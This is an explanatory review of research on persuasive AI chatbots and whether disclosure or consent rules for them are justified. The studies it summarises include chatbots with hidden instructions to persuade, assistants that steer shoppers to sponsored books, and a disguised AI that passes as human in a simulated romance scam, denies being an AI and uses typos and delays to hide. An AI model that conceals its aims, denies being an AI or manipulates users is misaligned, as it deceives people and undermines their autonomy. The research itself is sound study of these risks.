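# How people perceive persuasive AI agents, and whether disclosure or consent rules for them are justified

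## What is a persuasive AI agent, and what could a rule require of it?

A persuasive AI agent is an AI system that someone deploys to change people's attitudes or behaviour through what it says or does. Most current examples are chatbots that run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and its competitors. A campaign can use one to canvass for a policy, a shop to sell particular products, and a health service to persuade people to stop smoking. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Researchers disagree about whether this is the right thing to tell users and whether disclosure alone is enough.

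Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, built a persuasive chatbot for an experiment with 1,500 British adults. It appeared to participants as outreach from a campaign promoting a policy. The researchers had secretly instructed it to win users over to a particular stance, lead with facts and studies they were unlikely to know, push those who already agreed further, and not reveal that its goal was to persuade. A person talking to this chatbot might not know that it is a machine, who is behind it, that it has a fixed position to promote, or how it tries to persuade them. Different rules address different gaps in what the person knows. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had a shopping assistant steer people towards books that the researchers had secretly marked as sponsored.

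The words "set by whoever deploys it" leave out systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is mostly concerned with these systems. A model can learn to manipulate from manipulative text in its training data, or because training rewards it for clicks, viewing time or approval, all of which manipulation can raise. Disclosure rules do little in such cases, since a company cannot disclose an aim it does not know about.

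### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

In the narrow sense, persuasion means changing someone's mind or behaviour by means the person can inspect and reject, chiefly reasons and evidence. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses the word this way. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. Some AI researchers use "persuasion" for both. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), for example, divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. "Persuasive AI agent" has to be read in this wider sense, because an agent that aims to change someone's mind or behaviour could use either.

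Deception is the least disputed idea. To deceive someone is to intend them to believe something you think is false, and you can do this without lying. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping a person off a plane by telling them about recent crashes that really happened. Writers on AI mostly count deception as one kind of manipulation, but they disagree about what else counts.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. The manipulator intentionally and covertly finds and exploits weak points in how the target makes decisions, and the target could not easily find out. If this is right, disclosure comes close to solving the problem, because people can weigh an influence they know about. Carroll and colleagues lean toward a similar view, in which a person who knows about the influence and meaningfully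 assents to it is being persuaded.

The standard objection is that people often manipulate others openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, and gives the example of a teenager who nags for a new phone without hiding the wish for one. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who guilt-trip others openly have usually tried to hide it and failed. That may be true of guilt trips, but it does not explain the teenager's open nagging.

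The philosopher Robert Noggle offered a different test in 1996. He held that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet (a belief should be true, a fear should fit the danger), and that manipulation is the attempt to make someone's fall short. He defends a theory called the Mistake Account in his book *Manipulation* (2025). On the 1996 test, stirring up a groundless fear is manipulation even if the speaker announces it first, so disclosure helps only if it stops the fear from taking hold. Someone also has to decide which fears are groundless, and philosophers in this camp disagree about whether to judge that by the manipulator's own opinion or by the facts. The test also has trouble with nagging, which need not involve any mistake.

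Definitions of manipulation are even harder to apply to software. Carroll and colleagues sort them by four criteria, which are whether training gives the system an incentive to influence people, whether it acts with intent, how covert the influence is, and whether it does harm. They find problems with all four. For example, there is no agreed way to measure intent in an AI system, asking people whether they noticed an influence can prompt them to say yes, and deciding which changes of opinion are harmful is itself a political judgement. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind separate process harm from outcome harm. Any attempt to get round a person's reasoning counts as process harm, while outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. They test for process harm by counting manipulative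 cues in the model's output as a proxy.

Whether the campaign chatbot was manipulative depends on the definition. It argued from facts and evidence, so El-Sayed and colleagues would class it as a rational persuader, provided the facts were relevant and trustworthy. Akbulut and colleagues add that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals, and this chatbot was instructed to hide its goal. For Susser and colleagues, the answer would depend on whether people who knew they were hearing from a campaign could easily have worked out that goal. Under Noggle's test, it would depend on whether the selection of facts left them with a false picture. A law against "manipulation" would run into this dispute, while a law that requires a company to state what its chatbot is for could mostly avoid it.

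### The possible rules

The options form a rough ladder, from a small mark on a message to a ban on certain methods.

| Rule | What the person gets | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | Notice that an AI generated this message or other content | Who sent it, and why |
| Identity disclosure | Notice that the conversation partner is an AI | Whose AI it is, and whether it has a position to push |
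| Sponsor disclosure | The name of whoever is paying, or a mark on the items they pay to promote | How hard the system will steer, and by what means |
| Intent disclosure | Notice that the system is trying to persuade, and towards what | Whether its arguments are any good |
| Consent rule | The power to refuse before the attempt starts, or before the system uses personal data for it | What happens after the person agrees |
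| Limits on tactics | Freedom from certain methods, even for people who never read notices | The system's aim, unless another rule reveals it |

In practice, the levels of disclosure overlap. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's identity disclosure was also an AI label, because it combined the EU's "AI generated" badge with a banner reading "you are chatting with an AI chatbot". Their intent disclosure named the chatbot's stance, quoted its instructions, described its method, and warned that it had been told not to admit what it was doing. A legislator could require much less, such as a bare statement of purpose, and still call it intent disclosure. A general warning that AI systems can be instructed to persuade, without details of what this one will argue, falls outside these levels. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) compared such a warning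 with no warning and, in one study, with a version that added the chatbot's specific motives.

Unlike limits on tactics, consent depends on disclosure of the agent's intent. As Carroll and colleagues note, people cannot consent to an influence they don't know about, so those who tick a consent box that mentions only "AI features" have agreed to very little.

A rule can also serve different purposes. It can inform people, which a researcher can check by asking them afterwards what they knew. It can protect them by making them less swayed in cases where being swayed would be bad for them. Or people may simply have a right to know who is trying to persuade them and why, whatever they do with that knowledge. If an experiment finds that a disclosure doesn't change attitudes, that is evidence against the claim that it protects people, but not against the other two justifications. A drop in persuasion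 isn't always protection either, because people lose something when they resist a chatbot's sound arguments.

### Two theories of what a disclosure does

Most of the experiments draw on one or both of two older theories. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, complained that research on persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders. In their model, the target knows something about the topic, something about the persuader, and something about persuasion itself. This third kind, called persuasion knowledge, covers the tactics people use and what they hope to get. Once someone recognises a tactic, its meaning changes for them. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* illustrates this with a restaurant whose page on a review site lacks a hygiene grade. A naive reader sees an oversight or a glitch, while one who knows why businesses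 leave things out may suspect the restaurant of hiding a bad grade.

Under the model, a disclosure should matter when it tells people something about the persuader's purpose that they had not already worked out, and should do little when the purpose is obvious. An identity disclosure is therefore less likely to matter. Many users will already know that they are typing to a chatbot, and the rest will learn what it is but not its purpose. An intent disclosure tells them the purpose, but the model does not imply that they must then resist. They may examine the argument more closely and decide that it is a good one.

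It is uncertain how well the model applies to machines. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, point out that it was designed for human persuaders and doesn't account for an agent that can change its personality or retrieve huge amounts of information. People build up persuasion knowledge over years of dealing with salespeople and advertisements, and little of it may apply to a chatbot with a relevant statistic for every objection.

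The other theory is reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm set out in 1966. People believe they are free to think and choose as they like. When something threatens that freedom, and an attempt to persuade them is enough to do so, they feel an unpleasant arousal, called reactance, and act to restore the freedom. According to *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, they usually do this by arguing back, criticising the source, or moving towards the position the message opposed, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. Researchers measure reactance with questionnaires. The one in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* asked people whether a message had threatened their freedom to choose, how irritated or angry it made them, and how negative their thoughts were while watching.

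Reactance makes disclosure riskier. A banner saying that a chatbot will try to change your opinion alerts people to a threat, and some people may then resist whatever the chatbot says, including good arguments. Reactance and persuasion knowledge are hard to tell apart because both theories predict that people who have seen a disclosure will argue back more, and *This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents* predicts that both processes operate together. Anger and boomerang effects, in which people move away from the position being argued, are better clues. If a disclosure lowers persuasion without either of these, persuasion knowledge is the more natural explanation.

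### How the experiments work and how to read them

Most of the evidence on disclosure comes from one kind of experiment, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's is typical. Participants read a policy and answered three questions about it on sliders from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the answers. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to see no notice, the identity disclosure, or both the identity and intent disclosures. The notices appeared on a card that people had to keep open for at least ten seconds. Everyone then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with the same chatbot and answered the three questions again. The chatbot's server received no information about which notice, if any, each person had seen. The attitude shift is the difference between a person's average scores before and after the conversation.

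Because the assignment is random, groups of about 500 people should be alike on average in everything except the notice, so a difference in their shifts is evidence of the notice's effect. Everyone needs to have the conversation in a test of disclosure, but measuring how persuasive the chatbot is requires a comparison group that doesn't have it. Akbulut and colleagues gave their comparison group information cards to read instead. Those cards also favoured one side, so their results show the effect of a conversation beyond that of slanted reading.

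A 10-point shift would move someone from slightly against a policy (45) to slightly in favour (55). Simon compares it to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. But the shift is an average, so a few people could have moved a long way while many did not move at all.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide a difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. The result is called *d*. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's pilot, the standard deviation was 24.5 points, so a difference of 3.7 points is a *d* of 0.15. In their final sample, the standard deviation after the conversation was about 27 points, which would give nearly the same *d*, 0.14.

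Every estimate also comes with a confidence interval. A 95% interval is a range produced by a method that would capture the true value in at least 95% of repetitions of the study. When the interval for a difference includes zero, researchers call the difference non-significant. This doesn't mean that there is no effect, though readers often take it that way. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that the study may have been too small to tell.

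Showing that a disclosure makes no meaningful difference requires an equivalence test. Researchers first choose the largest difference they would ignore, then check whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set this limit at 3.7 points. People who saw the identity disclosure differed from those who saw nothing by 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. (The interval is 90% because the method runs two tests, one for each direction, at 5% each.) The whole interval lies within ±3.7, so the two groups count as equivalent. If the study had recruited a quarter as many people and found the same 0.06, the interval would have been about twice as wide, from roughly −4.0 to 4.1. The difference would still have been non-significant, but the researchers could no longer have ruled out an effect of 3.7 points.

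The limit for equivalence is a matter of judgement. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) planned its sample around the same *d* of 0.15, which was about a quarter of the persuasion in its pilot, and the researchers admit to having "no scientific justification for this number". For Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the limit of 3.7 points is 29% of the 12.6 points by which the chatbot moved people who saw no notice. A result of "equivalent" therefore doesn't by itself rule out a reduction of a fifth, which some people might think worthwhile. The interval is more informative because it excludes any reduction of more than about 2 points, or 16%.

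These experiments pay people to read what the chatbot writes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) points out that in ordinary use the message first has to reach people, and many avoid politics when they can. Participants also had to sit through the disclosure card and then stay for at least two rounds of chat, whereas a voter at home could click past the notice, or read it and close the window. If disclosures work partly by making people leave, this design will miss that effect.

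## How much do AI agents change what people think and do?

In paid experiments, one conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade often moves people's views on a policy by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Campaign advertisements and skilled human persuaders change views less under similar conditions. But when researchers hid persuasion in eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use, people's views barely changed.

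### What one conversation does to attitudes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, reports the largest set of experiments. Working with the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, they tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The conversations moved attitudes by about 10 points on average compared with a control group. Simon reports that a conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a single static message, depending on the model.

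Post-training and instructions raised persuasion most. Post-training, which is further training after a model has learned to produce language, increased it by up to 51% when researchers trained models to persuade. The choice of instructions increased it by up to 27%, and the best instruction was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and demographics, a common fear since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, made little difference.

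The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An operator who only asks a chatbot to lead with facts, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did, may therefore unintentionally get more false claims.

Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*). Likely Trump voters who talked to a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points. The chatbots relied mostly on facts and evidence, some of it wrong, and those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims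 in all three countries.

These effects are larger than those of typical video advertisements, but Lin and colleagues took the advertising figures from earlier experiments on other people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared the two directly. Some of their participants watched a 30-to-60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, and others discussed the question with a chatbot. The video raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, chatbots arguing against an increase beat an advertisement by 13.6 percentage points to 5.9. That second comparison is weaker, because a technical fault blanked out the video and the researchers had to adapt a figure from an earlier study. (All of these are changes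 in the share of people who support or oppose a policy, so they aren't comparable with the 10 points above.)

The chatbots also had more room to argue, writing 614 words in a typical conversation, while a one-minute video has time for perhaps 150. So the experiment shows that a conversation has a larger effect than a short video, which is useful for a campaign to know, but it can't show that the AI is more persuasive per word.

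Chen and colleagues also found evidence that telling a model to use information doesn't always make it more persuasive. In a second experiment with newer models, this instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Operators therefore can't assume that a technique that works on one model will work on another.

### AI against expert human persuaders

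*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI persuaders on the same task. Participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI, so the results describe persuasion without disclosure. The AI persuaders moved people about 13 points further than a control conversation in which people chatted with an AI about something non-political.

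| Human persuaders | Preparation | Attitude shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Two 4-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
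| Professional canvassers | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After using it, the debaters made more factual claims, but their improvement of about one point could have been due to chance.

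Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies did close the gap with the coached debaters. Normally the AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' pace and length, the difference was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), so a lead of even two points is unlikely.

The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the study's human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Participants' sense that a persuader had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

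This is good evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't prove that facts are what persuade people, because the restriction changed the AI's speed, length and number of claims all at once. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people might simply mistake a large number of arguments for a strong case. Chen and colleagues rated 4,790 of their own conversations and found, in an exploratory analysis, that those relying more on sources and numbers were no more persuasive than the rest. Whatever the mechanism, the effect of volume casts doubt on the hope that disclosure will make people scrutinise an argument more closely, because someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing for one side still has dozens of claims to check in a quarter of an hour.

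The contest also favored the AI. Canvassers had to work without voice or facial expression, and none of the humans could use prepared answers because the interface blocked pasting. The persuaders were all strangers, and people may listen more to a friend or their own doctor. Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4.

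### Donations and petitions

People can change an answer on a slider without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what people did. In their last experiment, they gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate some or all of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, conversations with professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and conversations with an AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years. The AI was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

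The sums were tiny, however, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that we can learn much about real giving from fractions of a pound. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) examines whether conversations with AI can lead people to sign real petitions. It draws on 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults and uses eight petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. They could stop at any point. Persuasive conversations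 with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

The chatbots that changed attitudes most apparently did not also collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few data points, these estimates are very imprecise (the 95% intervals run from roughly −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79), so a moderate relationship is still possible.

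Filling the conversation with information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for instructions that let the model combine every technique, including emotional appeals and getting people to plan when and how they would act. The chatbots changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but increased signing mainly among people who did.

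Attitude experiments alone can't show how a disclosure rule would affect what people do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinions about a policy. A notice that leaves those opinions unchanged might still make a supporter less willing to hand over an email address, or it might do nothing to stop a chatbot from turning mild sympathy into a donation.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

All these experiments relied on paid conversations about a set topic. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla instead built an assistant for everyday use that could search the web, read files, write code and speak. Registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota spent four weeks getting used to it, and then the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

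For 1,422 people, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or taxes. Another 1,106 people used the assistant without those instructions. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but during the final survey they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a separate chatbot.

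Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. When Velez and colleagues treated one survey question as if it were a ballot proposal, stealth persuasion changed 1% of votes and the overt conversation changed 21%. The stealth effect on attitudes is hard to distinguish from zero. It is significant on the preregistered one-sided test, but its 95% interval runs from just below zero to 0.069.

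Many people in the stealth group never saw an argument. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of them. The researchers then put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home screen, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study. Basic income still came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

Rare exposure explains only part of the gap between the effects of the hidden instructions and the overt conversation. If the hidden instructions could affect only the 60% of people who encountered the topic, the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations across the whole group implies an effect of 0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 per exposed person. Velez and colleagues estimate 0.068. They divide by 0.51 instead, because among people who took the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the share who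 had heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. On either estimate, an exposed person moved less than a fifth as far as someone who had the overt conversation. If everyone had been exposed, the gap would have shrunk from about 0.33 standard deviations to about 0.3.

Much of the rest is probably because the arguments were short. The sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in a typical stealth conversation and 212 in the overt one. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded, so repetition didn't make up for the short arguments.

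Timing may also matter, because people answered the questions right after the overt conversation but possibly weeks after a stealth argument. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the estimate per exposed person was 0.14. This figure is only suggestive, because people's own behaviour determined whether they were in that group.

Secrecy doesn't seem to be what weakened the effect, because an assistant with a hidden aim can persuade people reasonably well once they are discussing the relevant subject. In a side experiment during the first month, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which had hidden instructions to present it favourably to some of them and even-handedly to the rest. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

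People in the stealth group were also slightly more likely to feel that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as everyone else. Velez and colleagues argue that a company wanting bigger effects would have to push harder, which would make it easier to catch.

Two features of the experiment should have made persuasion easier than it would be in real life. It covered one issue, on which few Americans have firm views, and it paid people $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. But other features may have made persuasion harder. The instructions were restrained, the researchers hadn't trained the models to persuade, participants knew that they might encounter persuasive material, and the assistant had only a month to earn their trust. The researchers cancelled a planned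 follow-up survey because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either effect would have lasted.

### Do laboratory studies overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues think AI agents probably do change what people think and do, and Simon agrees. Simon thinks it is easy to persuade someone who is listening but much harder to get their attention. People seldom give a chatbot the chance to persuade them. In the last week of September 2026, with midterm elections approaching, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

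Campaigns also have to pay to reach people. Simon cites an estimate that, with this expense included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful but too small to transform campaigning.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" and looks for real effects in those midterms. In one campaign that used chatbots to canvass by text message, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Even on the generous assumption that the chatbot changed the votes of 21% of those who replied, as the overt conversation did in the basic income experiment, the campaign would have changed the vote of only about one targeted person in 280.

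Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and Republicans then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because AI-generated advertisements are still advertisements and polls can be wrong for many reasons. The failed foreign influence operations that Tadepalli describes come from a series of OpenAI reports that began in 2024, the first of which predates the models that beat the debaters.

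The opposite reading is that overt persuasion at scale is still to come. Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, takes a middle view of today's systems, rating them as more persuasive than an average person but less persuasive than an average professional persuader. Linch gives the lack of visible real-world effects more weight than the experiments, but suspects that the experiments understate what the models can do, partly because ethics rules stop researchers from letting them lie freely. In an unauthorised experiment on Reddit, AI accounts that lied changed more minds than OpenAI's tests would have suggested.

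Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, argues that AI could soon surpass the best human persuaders. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, offers a reason to expect this even from honest systems. He argues that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find something that really is in their interest and show them the evidence, and that a capable enough AI could be extraordinarily good at finding actions that benefit both the person and whoever deploys the AI. Binder's argument is plausible, but it concerns future models and doesn't explain how they would get people to listen.

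In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg claims that millions of AI agents now converse covertly with users on social media and other platforms. If he is right, AI agents can reach an audience more easily than Simon believes. But the number of agents matters less than how many people answer them, and the 1.7% reply rate suggests that it would be hard to win an election this way.

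For mass political persuasion with current systems, the sceptics have the better evidence, but their conclusion doesn't carry over easily to other uses. The stealth assistant had to wait for someone to mention money or work, while customers come to a shopping assistant like the one Salvi and colleagues built wanting to talk about what to buy. Average effects on voters are also a poor guide to cases where persuading a single person is enough. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports of state-linked actors using AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers at Western companies, which can work even if almost every employer rejects them.

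## Do people notice that they are talking to an AI, or that it is steering them?

People seldom mistake a chatbot for a human when it doesn't pose as one. Nearly everyone who used Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's campaign chatbot without a disclosure notice knew it was an AI. People are much worse at recognising an AI account that poses as a person. Most also fail to notice when a chatbot they know to be an AI steers them towards a product. Identity disclosure could reveal that an account is run by an AI, but it would not reveal that a chatbot is steering its users.

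### Can people tell an AI from a person?

The usual measure of whether people notice they are talking to an AI is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge holds a text conversation and decides whether the partner is a human or a machine. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges spent five minutes talking with either a human or one of three AI systems. They took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time, but they correctly identified real humans only 67% of the time. If half the partners had been GPT-4 and half human, the judges would have been right in about 57% of cases, not much better than chance.

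Jones and Bergen have since run a version in which the judge chats with a human and a machine at the same time. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* reports that judges often picked the machine as the human. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, this happened in both five-minute and 15-minute conversations. Jones says in the same article that it is "relatively easy" to prompt the models to do this, so an operator who wants to disguise an AI doesn't need special skill.

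*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that a model would find it harder to pass as human in Finnish. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, so the model met the study's criterion for passing. This doesn't prove that the judges were guessing, because the 95% interval for their accuracy on the 33 decided verdicts runs from roughly 35% to 68%. Finnish judges might therefore be right two times out of three.

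In some tests, people have recognized AI fairly well. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people told AI participants from human ones with 72% accuracy, perhaps partly because the AI participants wrote much longer messages. AI examiners were right only 47% of the time. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation, and none of its speech systems passed the Turing test. The people most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%, while education and gender made little difference. People may therefore get better at recognizing these systems as they get used to them, although the systems are improving too.

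All these judges knew that a machine might be present, and their only task was to look for it. Someone who gets a friendly message from a stranger usually has neither advantage.

### A week with a disguised AI

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested people who had no reason to suspect they were talking to an AI. The study was about romance-baiting, a scam in which someone builds a close relationship with the victim by text and then steers them into a fake investment. The 22 participants thought the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two supposedly human partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was an AI agent. Both partners followed an agenda based on real scammers' playbooks, though the researchers kept the conversations platonic.

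Some participants briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them concluded that it was human. One asked the agent whether it was using AI to write its answers, and believed it when it said it was typing between work projects. When the agent forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, participants accepted its excuse that it was forgetful.

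On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of people and the human partners persuaded 18%, or about ten people against four. This is weak evidence that AI is better at scamming than people are, because the human partners had six hours of training, the two sides recommended different apps, and participants sent most of their messages to the AI. These differences don't weaken the finding that the agent passed as human for a week, but the sample was small and came mostly from a university community.

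When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight bias, in which people reinterpret oddities they had explained away at the time. It could also be that the clues were already good enough, but participants had no reason to put them together. Their task was easier than a real victim's, because they only had to choose between two partners and would have been right half the time by guessing. Still, under either explanation, an identity disclosure would have given them information they lacked.

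By default, a language model answers at once in long, flawless paragraphs and never writes first. To disguise theirs, Gressel and colleagues made it split its replies into short bursts, add typos, wait a few minutes, go offline at night and check in after a long silence. A company's chatbot normally does none of this, and people reach it through a page that looks like a chatbot. How easily people recognise an AI therefore depends heavily on what the operator wants them to think.

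People can't reliably find out whether they are talking to an AI by asking it. Researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the same kind of human persona, then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the 300 replies disclosed that it came from an AI. These models are now old, but a newer one could do better only by refusing its operator's instructions.

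In actual scams, it can be hard to say whether the victim is talking to a person or an AI. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies for a human to send. None described a scam in which AI handled the whole relationship, and insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than the software. Telling victims that they are talking to an AI would therefore describe these conversations poorly, even if criminals could be made to disclose it.

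### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

The best evidence on whether people notice an AI's aim comes from a shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

About 400 people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and offered five books at a time. The chatbot had four versions. The neutral version put the sponsored book first but described every book the same way. The persuasive version was instructed to push the sponsored book hard and never mention the sponsorship. A third version also pushed the sponsored book, but people were warned that the chatbot would promote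 some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those products. The fourth was instructed to persuade subtly enough that nobody would become suspicious.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book rather than take $1, before and after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1%, then 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3%, then 27.0% |
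| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6%, then 32.4% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8%, then 33.8% |
| Persuading chatbot avoiding suspicion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2%, then 33.0% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. The gap between a search page and a neutral chatbot was only 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models.

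To measure detection accuracy, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% of people reported a bias and were right about 80.1% of the books they named, which multiplies out to the 17.9%. So people who became suspicious usually knew which books the chatbot was promoting. Some of the reports are probably noise, though, because even with the search page 11.7% of people reported a bias, and their guesses about which books it favoured were close to chance.

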